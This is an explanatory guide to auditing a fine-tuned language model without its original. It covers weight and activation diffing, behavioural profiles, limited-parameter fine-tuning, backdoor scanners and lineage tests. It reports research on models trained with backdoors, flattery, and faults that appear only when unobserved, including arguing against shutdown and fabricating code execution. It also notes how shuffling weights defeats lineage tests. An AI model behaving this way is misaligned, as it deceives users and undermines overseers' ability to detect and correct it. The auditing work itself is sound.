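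The customer-service model falls somewhere between these cases. Its training transcripts share a subject but are more varied than fabricated documents about one baking technique. Minder and colleagues found weaker, partly readable traces in models trained on this sort of specialised but varied data. Even a clear trace might not answer the company's question, because both methods are good at finding what the training examples have in common, and every transcript is about customer service, whether or not the employee flatters the customer. An auditor could correctly recover words such as "refund" and "delivery" without learning anything about flattery.

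### Differences in weights

With both sets of weights, an auditor can compare the models without running either. The weight difference is ΔW = W_changed − W_original. For a fine-tune made with a low-rank adapter, this is the product BA of the adapter's two matrices, usually multiplied by a scaling factor. ΔW may contain millions of numbers, so the auditor needs some way to interpret it.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, do this by comparing ΔW with the weight differences of other fine-tunes whose training they know. Their method, TRACE, looks for signs that someone trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It has four steps:

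1. Fine-tune several copies of the original on answers that comply with harmful requests, several on refusals, and several on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding.
2. Average the weight differences within each group. Call the harmful average μ_C. The averages for refusals and harmless tasks, combined with equal weight, give the non-harmful average μ_N.
3. Find the amounts a and b, neither of them negative, that make a·μ_C + b·μ_N as close as possible to the ΔW under audit.
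4. Compute the score s = a / (a + b).

If a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, for example, the score is 0.25, which means that the change is more like the non-harmful fine-tunes than the harmful ones. The auditor can rank models by this score, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful.

Bao and colleagues trained 760 models from four originals, varying the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100%. Within each of the four families, the score ranked the models almost exactly by that share, with rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992. They also trained pairs of models on identical prompts, one to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. TRACE distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.988, so it was detecting more than the presence of harmful requests in the training data.

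In a separate set of 300 models, those with higher TRACE scores were generally easier to attack with prompts designed to get past refusals. The rank correlation ranged from 0.716 for Mistral to 0.931 for Llama. An auditor could therefore use TRACE to choose which models to test first, but it can't replace the tests, since models with similar scores may behave differently.

TRACE needs reference fine-tunes as well as the original model. Its results became fairly stable with four to eight references in each of the three groups, or 12 to 24 training runs in total. These runs also have to start from the original, so an auditor without it can neither do the subtraction nor train the references.

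The references also limit what the method can detect. Bao and colleagues tested it on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. These models wrote toxic text almost every time the trigger "SolidGoldMagikarp" appeared, and almost never otherwise. TRACE scored an AUC of 0.232, much worse than guessing, so it usually rated a backdoored model as less harmful than a model without the backdoor. After the researchers added 24 backdoored fine-tunes to the references for each original, the average AUC rose to 0.721, with a range from 0.563 for OLMo, close to guessing, to 0.990 for Qwen. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because the references may not include the kind of change that was made to it.

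Another approach decomposes ΔW without any references. Singular value decomposition splits a grid of numbers into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. The largest patterns may correspond to the main things the model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2026) uses this method to monitor and control fine-tuned models. When Bao and colleagues adapted it to detect harmful training, it scored between 0.566 and 0.661 in their four main tests. Measuring the size of ΔW did better in all four, at 0.643 to 0.744, and TRACE scored between 0.911 and 1.000. These results suggest that a weight difference is hard to interpret without examples of known changes to compare it with, though they are not a fair test of *Watch the Weights* at the job it was designed for.

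### Better prompts or a second model

These comparisons take effort that an auditor might better spend on questioning the changed model. *AuditBench* (2026) offers some support for this. Researchers made this collection of 56 models, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, to compare auditing tools. The tools that most helped its auditing agent generated varied prompts, and an auditor can use such tools without the original.

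But researchers have also reported that agents comparing two models beat agents auditing a single model when the change is subtle. This makes sense, because varied prompts help only if the auditor can recognise an unusual reply. Suppose the original went along with customers' mistakes 12% of the time and the changed model does so 18%. No single reply from the changed model would look odd, since the original sometimes gave replies like it. An auditor with both models can send them the same few thousand prompts and see the rise.

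These results are compatible. The hard part of detecting a strange behaviour that anyone would recognise on sight is finding a prompt that brings it out, but when an ordinary behaviour has changed only in frequency, the hard part is knowing how frequent it used to be. The company's question about flattery is mostly about frequency, so the original would help its auditor more than a better prompt generator would. An auditor with both could use Diff Mining to choose subjects, generate varied prompts about them, and then compare the two models' replies.

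### When the reference is not the exact original

An auditor who lacks the original may be tempted to subtract a related model instead, or even the changed model itself running under a safety prompt. *JUMP* includes a test of the first idea. The researchers kept the fine-tuned LLaDA models and the choice of masked tokens the same, and changed only the model they subtracted. The last column gives the share of training documents found when the test wrongly flags 10% of outside documents:

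| Model subtracted | AUC | Training documents found |
|---|---|---|
| The exact original | 0.902 | 75% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the assistant version | 0.695 | 34% |
| LLaDA-1.5, a related model of similar size | 0.695 | 34% |
| A smaller model distilled from the family | 0.605 | 21% |
| None | 0.562 | 15% |

The related models were better than nothing, but most of the advantage disappeared. The reason follows from the subtraction. If R is the related model, then:

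log p_changed − log p_R = (log p_changed − log p_original) + (log p_original − log p_R)

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning, and the second is an error that varies from token to token. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the probability of "ferrets" from 0.02 to 0.03. If the related model gives it 0.04, the auditor gets a negative gap and wrongly concludes that fine-tuning made the word less likely.

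Related models did work for choosing which tokens to mask. As long as the researchers subtracted the exact original, the AUC stayed between 0.897 and 0.904 whichever model in the family they used to choose the tokens. An approximate original can therefore be good enough for choosing which tokens to examine but too inaccurate for measuring what changed at those tokens.

Minder and colleagues got a more encouraging result with activations. They fine-tuned two chat assistants on fabricated documents containing five sets of false facts, then compared the fine-tuned models with the pretrained models instead of the original assistants. The difference therefore included all the assistant training, and the traces of the false facts were fainter, but the agent identified the subject about as well as it had using the original assistants. The substitution probably did less damage here because assistant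 training leaves little readable trace of its own with this method, and because the agent needed to identify only a general subject, whereas *JUMP* has to judge individual documents from small shifts in probability.

The effect of using the wrong original is harder to predict when comparing weights. TRACE assumes a trusted copy of the original. If the auditor subtracts a related model's weights instead, ΔW also includes the difference between that model and the original, which may be much larger than the change from fine-tuning. But the score depends only on the part of ΔW that lines up with the reference fine-tunes, so even a large error in unrelated directions would not affect it. Researchers could test the effect by rescoring the 760 models with the wrong weights subtracted.

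The success with the pretrained models also depends on the subject being unusual. Ordinary assistant training does not teach a model false facts about baking, so an auditor who finds them can reasonably attribute them to the later fine-tuning. The same reasoning would not work for flattery, because the assistant's developer may have introduced it.

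## What can be learned from the changed model alone

An auditor without the original model, or anything close to it, can question the customer-service model as often as they like. If they have its weights, they can also train it further and measure how quickly it learns a suspected behaviour. These experiments can show a lot about the model as it is now, but much less about how it got that way.

### Behavioural profiles

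A behavioural profile gives the rate at which a model shows each behaviour of interest on a fixed set of prompts, and the uncertainty in each rate. The auditor settles the prompts, settings and scoring rule before reading any replies, so that suspicions raised by the replies can't influence these choices.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this for 13 AuditBench models that their developers had fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They sent each model prompts meant to bring out its trained behaviour, and another language model scored most of the replies from 0 to 100. For flattery, a reply about weak work scored 0 if it honestly named the flaws and 100 if it only praised the work.

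The researchers also set a pass mark in advance. A model had to show its trained behaviour in more than half of its replies, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over Qwen3-14B had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. The six that failed include one trained to flatter users and one trained to go along with their mistakes. So a model trained to flatter may not stand out clearly, even on prompts written to reveal flattery.

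Kane and colleagues report their rates with Wilson intervals. If a model shows a behaviour in a share p of n replies, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 18 replies in 100, this gives the range of 12% to 27% used earlier. The formula also works when the count is zero, where the simpler textbook formula gives an interval with no width. If the model never shows a behaviour in 100 replies, its true rate on such prompts could still be as high as 3.7%. After 1,000 replies without the behaviour, the rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or about 4,000 conversations a month for a service that handles a million.

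These intervals assume the replies are independent. Twenty replies to each of 50 prompts carry less information than one reply to each of 1,000, because replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. The auditor can allow for this by resampling whole prompts, instead of single replies, when estimating uncertainty.

Scoring errors are a bigger problem with one model than with two. Suppose the scorer correctly flags a share s of the flattering replies and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones. If the true rate of flattery is p, then:

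observed rate = f + (s − f)·p

Suppose a scorer flags a fraction s = 90% of replies that show the behavior and f = 5% of those that don't. If the true rate is p, the observed rate is f + (s − f)p, so an observed rate of 18% means a true rate of about 15%. If the scorer makes errors at the same rates on two models, subtracting their observed rates gives (s − f)(p1 − p0), where p1 and p0 are their true rates, and the added f cancels. With a single model it remains, so the auditor needs to label a sample of replies by hand to estimate f.

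### Contrasts within one model

A profile shows how often the model flatters, but not what triggers the flattery. To find out, the auditor can change one feature of the prompt and compare the rates of flattery with and without the change.

Kane and colleagues used prompt pairs of this kind to train models that misbehave only when they appear to be unsupervised. In one pair, both system prompts describe an assistant that helps people plan fitness events. One adds "All interactions are audited for safety before delivery", and the other adds "Interactions reach the user unfiltered". The prompts are otherwise identical, so if a model omits safety warnings more often under the second prompt, by more than chance would explain, the difference between the two added sentences is the cause.

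Suppose the customer-service model agrees with 18% of customers' mistakes under the company's system prompt, but only 6% when the auditor deletes the line "Keep every customer happy". The line then causes a 12-percentage-point increase in the present model's rate of agreement with mistakes on these prompts. The auditor can establish this without the original model, and it gives the company something it can fix now.

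The changed model agreed 18% of the time with the line and 6% without it, but this difference does not show whether fine-tuning changed anything. The original might have had the same rates, in which case fine-tuning made no difference. Or it might have agreed 6% of the time either way, in which case fine-tuning taught the model to react to the line.

The two prompts have to be closely matched for the contrast to mean much. One AuditBench model gives glowing feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and Kane and colleagues checked this with two prompts that differ only in whether the user works at Anthropic or OpenAI. They used a less closely matched pair for a model trained to protect animals, with one prompt about trapping rats in a garage and the other about draining water from it. If the model refuses only the rat prompt, the cause could be the animals, the traps or the killing. Even with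 the employer pair, a difference in feedback could come from extra praise for Anthropic users or extra criticism for OpenAI users. A third prompt that names no employer would help to distinguish these.

Finding a phrase that sets off a behaviour may also mislead an auditor about what someone trained into the model, because a phrase can work without anyone having chosen it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports experiments on two chat models with planted backdoors. Words other than the trained trigger also produced harmful replies, and moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference.

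A trigger's effect also doesn't show when the trigger was trained into the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. If a company fine-tuned Gaperon-8B on service transcripts and the trigger survived, an auditor with only the fine-tuned model could easily blame the company for it.

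With the weights, an auditor can compare the model's activations on the two prompts as well as its replies. *LLM Forensics* (2026) does this for triggers that make a model switch languages. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's activations into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Switching off other features, in the main stream of activations that runs between layers, did suppress the change. An auditor who finds a feature that correlates with flattery should therefore switch it off and check that the flattery decreases before calling the feature a cause.

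### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

A prompt contrast works only if the auditor guesses which phrase to vary. Kane and colleagues propose a test that does not require this guess. Its premise is that a model needs less training to show a behaviour openly if it already shows that behaviour in some hidden context. The test has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred examples of an assistant blatantly showing the suspected behaviour, without the context thought to trigger it.
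2. Pick a random fraction p of the model's trainable parameters, usually those of a low-rank adapter, and freeze the rest.
3. Train on the examples, typically for 100 steps, and score the model's replies to new prompts.
4. Repeat the training with every trainable parameter free to change.
5. Divide the score from step 3 by the score from step 4.

The result is a ratio that Kane and colleagues call Recovered Elicitability:

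R(p) = score after training a fraction p / score after training all of them

If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if p is too large, every model learns the behaviour, including those that had no tendency toward it. Useful values of p were usually between 3% and 25%.

Kane and colleagues tested the idea on five pairs of models that they made from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair had a hidden fault that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies. The faults were endorsing flawed reasoning, omitting risks, leaving tasks unfinished, arguing against being shut down, and recommending tempting quick fixes. The other model was trained on the same prompts, but always with good answers. When the researchers then trained 5% of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the fault, the model with the hidden fault showed it more strongly than its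 partner in all five pairs.

Ten other attacks had failed to tell the partners apart, but they mostly asked a model to explain its own bad habit or started a confession for it to finish. The scorer counted a reply only if it described the habit and offered a plausible cause. None of the attacks tried different system prompts. An auditor who thought to add a sentence about unreviewed replies would probably have found all five faults with an ordinary contrast, so the experiment shows the new test's value mainly for auditors who would not have thought to add that sentence.

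The second experiment used the seven AuditBench models that had passed the profile screen, with training examples that only resembled the hidden behaviour. For example, the examples for the model that praises Anthropic researchers showed an assistant endorsing everyday plans despite evidence against them, such as a bookshop's new window display that had reduced the number of visitors. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B, and the difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters could change.

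This result is encouraging because a real auditor will rarely have examples that match the hidden behaviour exactly. But the screen had already removed the six models with the faintest behaviours, including the two closest to the customer-service case. Both experiments also compared the suspect with Qwen3-14B, the original from which all seven models came, which an auditor in this position does not have.

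### Control behaviours in place of a control model

To do without a second model, the auditor can train the suspect on several different behaviours and see which one it learns from the fewest parameters. The comparison changes as follows, where M is the suspect, C a control model, D the examples of the suspected behaviour and D′ the examples of some other behaviour:

- with a control model: R for M on D, minus R for C on D
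- with a control behaviour: R for M on D, minus R for M on D′

A control model has to resemble the suspect model in everything except the hidden tendency. For a model with no tendency toward either behaviour, the control behaviour has to be about as hard to learn as the suspected one.

The main test of this used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that nobody had altered for the experiment. An earlier automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that make the model claim to have run code when it had not. After about a million attempts, the search had found none that make it lash out at the user, and after about 920,000, none that make it recommend hard drugs. On Kane and colleagues' 50 test prompts, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 for all three behaviours, so an ordinary profile would not have distinguished between them.

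After training on 5% of the adapter's parameters, R was 0.64 for fabricated code execution (95% interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Lashing out first appeared at 10% and recommending drugs at 15%. The test results therefore matched those of the search, even though the test did not use the prompts the search had found.

Still, the three behaviours may have differed in how easy they were to learn. A false claim to have run some code can fit inside an ordinary, helpful answer, while insulting the user or recommending drugs goes against most of what an assistant learns in training. Dividing by the score from full training adjusts for how well a model can eventually learn a behaviour, but not for how hard it is to start learning it. The examples also came from different models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing those of fabricated execution and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the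 other two sets. Training a model that does not fabricate execution on the same three sets would show how much of the gap comes from the examples.

Kane and colleagues' experiment on the five faulty Qwen3-8B models includes this check. They trained each model on all five sets of examples, so each set was also used to train four models without the matching fault. With 5% of parameters trainable, four of the models came close to their fully trained score only on the behaviour they already had. The exception was the model that leaves tasks unfinished. None of the five learned that behaviour well, including the one that already had it, so a low ratio can mean that a behaviour is hard to teach rather than that the model lacks the tendency.

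The ratio also ignores how strongly a model showed the behaviour before training, which matters in a test on Google's Gemma3-27b-it. This model tends to write as if in distress after several rounds of failure. With 5% of adapter parameters trained, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for two control behaviours, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in nearly every sentence. But Gemma scored 15 for distress before training and 39 after full training, so R would have been 0.38 with no training. Subtracting the starting score from both parts of the ratio gives about 0.83, which still supports the conclusion. The denominator is less stable, because the fully trained model reached 61 after 20 steps before falling to 39. Against that peak, the 5% score of 35 would give a ratio of 0.57.

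For this reason the test suits behaviours that rarely appear on their own. The customer-service model already flatters people openly, so its auditor would learn more by testing for something it has not been seen to do, such as concealing a customer's right to a refund. The auditor could train it on examples of concealment and, for comparison, of two or three equally awkward habits that nobody suspects it of having.

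If the model learns concealment from 5% of the parameters but the other habits only from 25%, that would be evidence of a latent tendency to conceal refund rights. The test would give a similar result whether the tendency came from the company's transcripts, the assistant's original developer or pretraining. For example, Kane and colleagues found Gemma's distress and Qwen3.6's fabricated execution in the models as released, but did not establish which stage of training produced either.

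The test does not reveal the hidden context either. It needs access to the weights, although Kane and colleagues suggest that providers could adapt their fine-tuning interfaces to run it. On the Qwen3-8B models, a run took 14 to 89 minutes on one GPU, so testing several behaviours at several fractions is practical for small models.

Kane and colleagues say their work on limited-parameter fine-tuning (LPF) "does not provide evidence that LPF is a reliable auditing tool". They did not measure its false-positive or false-negative rates, tried few behaviours, and did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. For now, an auditor can reasonably use a high ratio to decide where to search for triggering prompts, but a reply that conceals a refund right would be much better evidence than the ratio.

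### Traces of particular kinds of training

Without the original model, *JUMP* could barely distinguish training documents from others. A training method may leave a broader mark on a model than any single document does, and some researchers have looked for such marks in finished models.

One candidate is unlearning, in which a developer trains a model to lose specific knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) applied two unlearning methods to four chat models. One, NPO, pushes the model's answers on the forbidden material away from its original answers. The other, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activations on that material and disturbs its activations on other material less. The researchers then trained small classifiers to classify replies as coming from an original model or an unlearned one.

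NPO was easy to detect from text alone, even in replies to unrelated questions, because it had damaged the model's writing overall. RMU was harder to detect this way. On unrelated multiple-choice questions, the text classifier was right 96% of the time for Yi-34B but only 54% for Zephyr-7B, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Classifiers that used activations from just before the model's final output were more than 98% accurate when trained and tested on the same kind of model.

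But those classifiers had learned from the original as well as the unlearned model. An auditor without the original has to train a classifier on some other model and hope that it transfers. Chen and colleagues tested this for RMU, with half of the test prompts about the forbidden subjects and half unrelated:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on Zephyr-7B | Tested on Llama-3.1-8B | Tested on Qwen2.5-14B | Tested on Yi-34B |
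|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 99.9% | 75.0% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0% | 99.6% | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Yi-34B | 94.2% | 75.3% | 95.4% | 99.9% |

Most of the classifiers transferred well, but the one trained on Llama performed close to chance on every other model, and the others were least accurate on Llama. With only four models, it's hard to predict how a classifier would do on a fifth.

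A classifier with an average accuracy of 75% can also have a high false-positive rate. It would get that score if it flagged every reply from the unlearned Llama and half of the replies from the untouched one. As with membership inference, the auditor needs the original to measure the false-positive rate.

The classifiers' data came only from original models and unlearned ones, not from models that had been badly quantized or fine-tuned on poor data. NPO is detectable because it damages the model's writing, and other kinds of damage might look similar. A model fine-tuned from an unlearned one might also keep the signs of unlearning, so even a correct detection would not show that the latest developer did the unlearning.

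### Backdoor tests without a clean reference

Backdoor detection often depends on the original too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that can often pick out one of the trigger's tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152 without running the suspect model. However, the method subtracts a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's and compares the result with a population of clean fine-tunes.

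Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, do without a reference model by comparing parts of the suspect model with each other. Their method works on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A typical backdoor makes the classifier assign any picture with a certain mark to one target class. Arazzi and Nocera reason that such a classifier has already learned a shortcut to that class, so training it further toward the class should take only a small change that fits well with its existing weights.

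For each class c, they train a small adapter on a few clean pictures of the class. If W is the layer's existing weights and ΔW the adapter's change to them, they measure the relative size of the change, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, and its alignment with W, which is the cosine of the angle between the two. They then express each measurement relative to the other classes and compute:

suspicion(c) = standardised alignment − standardised size

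The class with the highest suspicion is the likely target. For classifiers of digits, traffic signs and everyday objects, with 20% of the training pictures poisoned, choosing that class was correct in 86.7% of the backdoored models.

The method compares each class with the others instead of with the missing original, so it assumes that most classes are normal. Some class always scores highest, even in a clean model. Arazzi and Nocera therefore run the test again on artificial pictures generated from the model, and raise an alarm only if both runs give the same class. This raised an alarm for about 70% of backdoored models, but also for 25% of 48 clean ones.

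When backdoors are rare, a test with that rate of false alarms is wrong about most of the models it flags. If 50 of 1,000 models had a backdoor, the test would flag about 35 of them along with about 238 clean models, so only 13% of its alarms would be correct. The test falsely flagged 42% of clean models with ten classes and 8% of those with more. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the pictures, it found the target in only 42% of models, even when it was allowed to name several candidates.

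Arazzi and Nocera also tested whether the measurement reveals which pictures a model trained on. Adapting a classifier to its own training pictures took about as much change as adapting it to new pictures of the same class, while unfamiliar kinds of picture took more. The method can therefore detect that a model is familiar with a kind of content, but can't establish that a particular item was in the training data. All of these results come from image classifiers. A language model has no short list of classes to compare, so an auditor can't apply the method in its current form to the customer-service model.

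Bullwinkel and colleagues have built a scanner for language models, called Trigger-in-the-Haystack, that needs only the suspect model and no prior idea of the trigger. It gets the model to repeat examples memorised from poisoned training data, then tests phrases from them as possible triggers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried it on their own backdoored model and found only weak signs of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). A scan may therefore miss a backdoor because the model memorised too little of the poisoned data.

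Better scanners would not remove this uncertainty entirely. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that some modifications to image classifiers cannot be detected from the weights by any efficient method, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts generally assume.

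## Substitutes for the original: related models, prompted references and recovered weights

When an auditor measures a related model, or the changed model under another prompt, as a stand-in for the original, the true change has two parts:

true change = (changed − stand-in) + (stand-in − original)

The auditor can measure the first part but has to estimate or bound the second, the mismatch, because it depends on the missing original. Anyone who reports the first part alone as "the change" assumes that the mismatch is zero.

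Suppose the company also fine-tuned the same assistant for its sales team. The sales model agrees with 9% of customers' mistakes, and the customer-service model agrees with 18%, so the measured difference is 9 percentage points. If other evidence places the sales model within 4 points of the original, the original's rate was between 5% and 13%, and the change is between +5 and +13 points. (With 1,000 replies from each model, sampling error would widen this by about 3 points at each end.)

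Agreement rose unless the original's rate was at least 9 points above the sales model's. The auditor can report this break-even figure without estimating the mismatch, and people who know the models can judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

### Estimating the mismatch

The auditor could get the limit of 4 points from other related models. Suppose the company has four more fine-tunes of the same assistant, which agree with 5%, 8%, 10% and 13% of mistakes. None is more than 4 points from the sales model, so the auditor guesses that the original isn't either.

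This guess is weaker than it looks, because the original's rate could fall outside the range of the five fine-tunes. Even if the original were a typical member of the group, the chance of this would be one in three, since each of the six models would be equally likely to have the highest or the lowest rate. With 19 relatives, the chance would still be one in ten. But the original is not typical, because all the others descend from it. If every fine-tune made the assistant a little more agreeable, the original's rate might have been 3%, below all five, and the true change would be +15 points.

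Model families in which both the parent and the fine-tune are still available give a better estimate. The auditor can look for published assistants that other companies have fine-tuned for similar work, run each one and its parent on the same prompts, and record the difference in score. If the fine-tunes score between 1 point below and 6 points above their parents, the change in the customer-service model is between +8 and +15 points. This range assumes that fine-tuning changed the sales model's score about as much as it changed the scores of the other companies' models.

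In work on limited-parameter fine-tuning, Kane and colleagues could build control models that differed from the suspect model only in lacking the hidden behaviour. An auditor choosing among existing models has to accept whatever other differences their developers introduced.

Rare behaviours need much tighter limits on how far the stand-in may differ from the original. Suppose the customer-service model conceals a customer's right to a refund in 3 of every 1,000 replies, and the stand-in does so in 1 of every 1,000. A mismatch of 0.2 percentage points between the stand-in and the original would be enough to explain the whole increase, so knowing that the relatives are within 4 points of each other on a more common behaviour doesn't help. It's also hard to measure how far the relatives differ on concealment. A model that conceals the right in 1 of every 1,000 replies on average will not do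 so at all in 37% of 1,000-reply tests, so relatives with quite different rates may all score zero.

Two models with the same parent can also differ completely in a behaviour that someone trained into only one of them, as the *AuditBench* models do.

Ordinary tests may rank models incorrectly on rare behaviours. *BLOOM-WILT* describes an auditing pipeline that brings out rare misbehaviour in realistic conversations. The pipeline beat a baseline auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and its results overturned the models' previous safety rankings. An auditor who picked a model because it looked similar to the changed model's family on the older tests might therefore have chosen a poor substitute.

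### Testing whether two models are related

Before using a model as a substitute, the auditor should check that it is related to the original. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent, and the platform does not verify the parents that developers do name. Versions of the same model can also have different parents: the chat model Vicuna 1.5 descends from Meta's Llama 2, but Vicuna 1.1 does not.

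*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the models' weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. Training starts from random weights, so chance determines each unit's position. If two models had separate random starts, unit 500 of one has no particular reason to resemble unit 500 of the other. Fine-tuning usually changes each unit only slightly, so a fine-tune's unit 500 still resembles its parent's.

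The test has four steps:

1. In each layer, pair every unit of one model with a unit of the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
2. Measure how well the pairing preserves the order of the units.
3. Convert this into a p-value, the chance of such a close match if the models had separate random starts.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

For unrelated models, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.001 flags one unrelated pair in 1,000, whatever data the models trained on. Membership inference usually can't offer this guarantee because the tester lacks comparison models. When testing whether two models are related, the tester can make them by shuffling a model's units, which produces another model that the same training was just as likely to create.

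Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the related models was Llemma, which was derived from Llama 2 by training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

A developer can defeat this test by shuffling a fine-tune's units before release. Shuffling can make the test miss a related model, but not falsely match an unrelated one. A second version resists shuffling by pairing the two models' units twice, using two parts of the same layer that any shuffle must rearrange in the same way, and checking whether the pairings agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. It still linked a fine-tune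 to Llama 2 after the researchers replaced one block of the fine-tune's weights and retrained that block from scratch, and this held for each of the 32 layers.

A positive result means that the two models share some ancestry. It does not show which came first, so the stand-in could be the changed model's parent, sibling or child. A negative result does not rule out distillation, in which a developer trains a new model from random weights on another model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count two such models as unrelated, as does *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven lineage methods on models of known ancestry.

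Shared ancestry doesn't guarantee a small mismatch either. Zhu and colleagues also found that Code Llama's next-token probabilities differed more from those of Llama 2, the model it was fine-tuned from, than the first Llama's did from those of Amber, a model with a separate random start. An unrelated model can therefore be a better behavioural stand-in than a proven relative. The lineage test matters most for methods that subtract weights, because subtraction makes no sense between unrelated models, and for any argument that the stand-in differs from the original only by known training steps.

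Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is quicker because it reads only 100 to 300 MB of a model whose full download is roughly 15 GB. It compares that sample with 37 known foundation models. They tested it on 15 models with documented parents, using 8 candidate parents. It identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it produced no false positives in the other 107 pairs. This is a good result, but they chose the benchmark themselves, and the 107 pairs reuse the same few models. Even if the pairs were independent, zero errors would be consistent with a true false-positive rate of 3.5%.

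The tool does not pick between close candidates, such as versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral. The auditor then knows the family but not the original. The tool also reports scores for unrelated pairs, because a high similarity means little without them. In July 2025 an anonymous group found a correlation of 0.927 between parts of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days until someone compared it with unrelated pairs, which score roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

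Lineage is harder to establish without the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models' outputs match more often than those of unrelated models. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model but requires logits from the suspected source, and it assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to evade the test.

Output tests also make more mistakes. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' top-ranked tokens and separates same-lineage pairs from other pairs with an AUC of 0.859. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assigns a model to the family of the other model with the most similar single-token answers. It was right for 59.5% of 163 models, against 18.4% by chance. These tests can help an auditor list candidates, but I would want the weights or a statement from the developer before basing a claim about change on a candidate.

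### The changed model under a safety prompt

An auditor with no usable relative might use a prompt to create a reference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, introduces adversarial decoding, which compares the logits of a fine-tuned model with those of a reference model and exaggerates the differences as the fine-tuned model writes. The original would be the obvious reference, but when it is missing, the paper uses "a safety-prompted reference". The abstract does not specify which model receives the safety prompt, but an auditor who has only the changed model would have to use that one.

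In a simple version of this idea, the auditor scores each possible next token v after a question x as follows:

score(v) = log p(v | x) + α · [log p(v | x) − log p(v | safety prompt, x)]

Both probabilities come from the changed model, and α controls how much to exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose the auditor asks the customer-service model what it avoids telling customers. The model begins its answer with "Nothing" with probability 0.60, with or without the safety prompt. It begins with "Refunds" with probability 0.002 without the prompt and 0.0001 with it. In ordinary use, the auditor would see "Refunds" about once in 500 attempts. With α = 2, the weight on "Nothing" stays at 0.60, while the weight on "Refunds" rises by a factor of 20², or 400, to 0.80. "Refunds" is now more likely than "Nothing", and the auditor can read the rest of that answer.

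The workshop paper tests adversarial decoding and SVD rank truncation on AuditBench. Unlike adversarial decoding, SVD rank truncation needs the original. It takes the difference in weights between the original and the audited model, keeps only the largest pattern in that difference, and adds that pattern back to the original. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes the experiment, in which researchers gave each truncated model 15 prompts that invited a confession, and an agent built on GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one of the guesses was right for 85% to 98% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but for only 18% to 38% of those that had learned from example conversations.

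According to the workshop abstract, adversarial decoding matches this performance and "generalizes" to the prompted reference. The abstract gives no separate success rate for the prompted reference, so it does not show how much performance an auditor loses by using it instead of the original.

The low scores for models trained on conversations matter here because the customer-service model learned from conversations too. Those scores are probably low because a model can describe its behaviour more readily when it was trained on descriptions of that behaviour. Before the researchers trained the AuditBench models not to confess, those trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on conversations 10.5%. Each AuditBench model also has only one planted behaviour. When the researchers applied rank truncation to the model with 52 beliefs about reward models, the agent identified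 none of the beliefs when they kept only the largest pattern, and only three when they kept the two or three largest.

If the auditor uses the changed model as its own reference, the comparison includes no data from the original, so the auditor learns nothing about the original's rate. The same is true of the earlier contrasts between system prompts.

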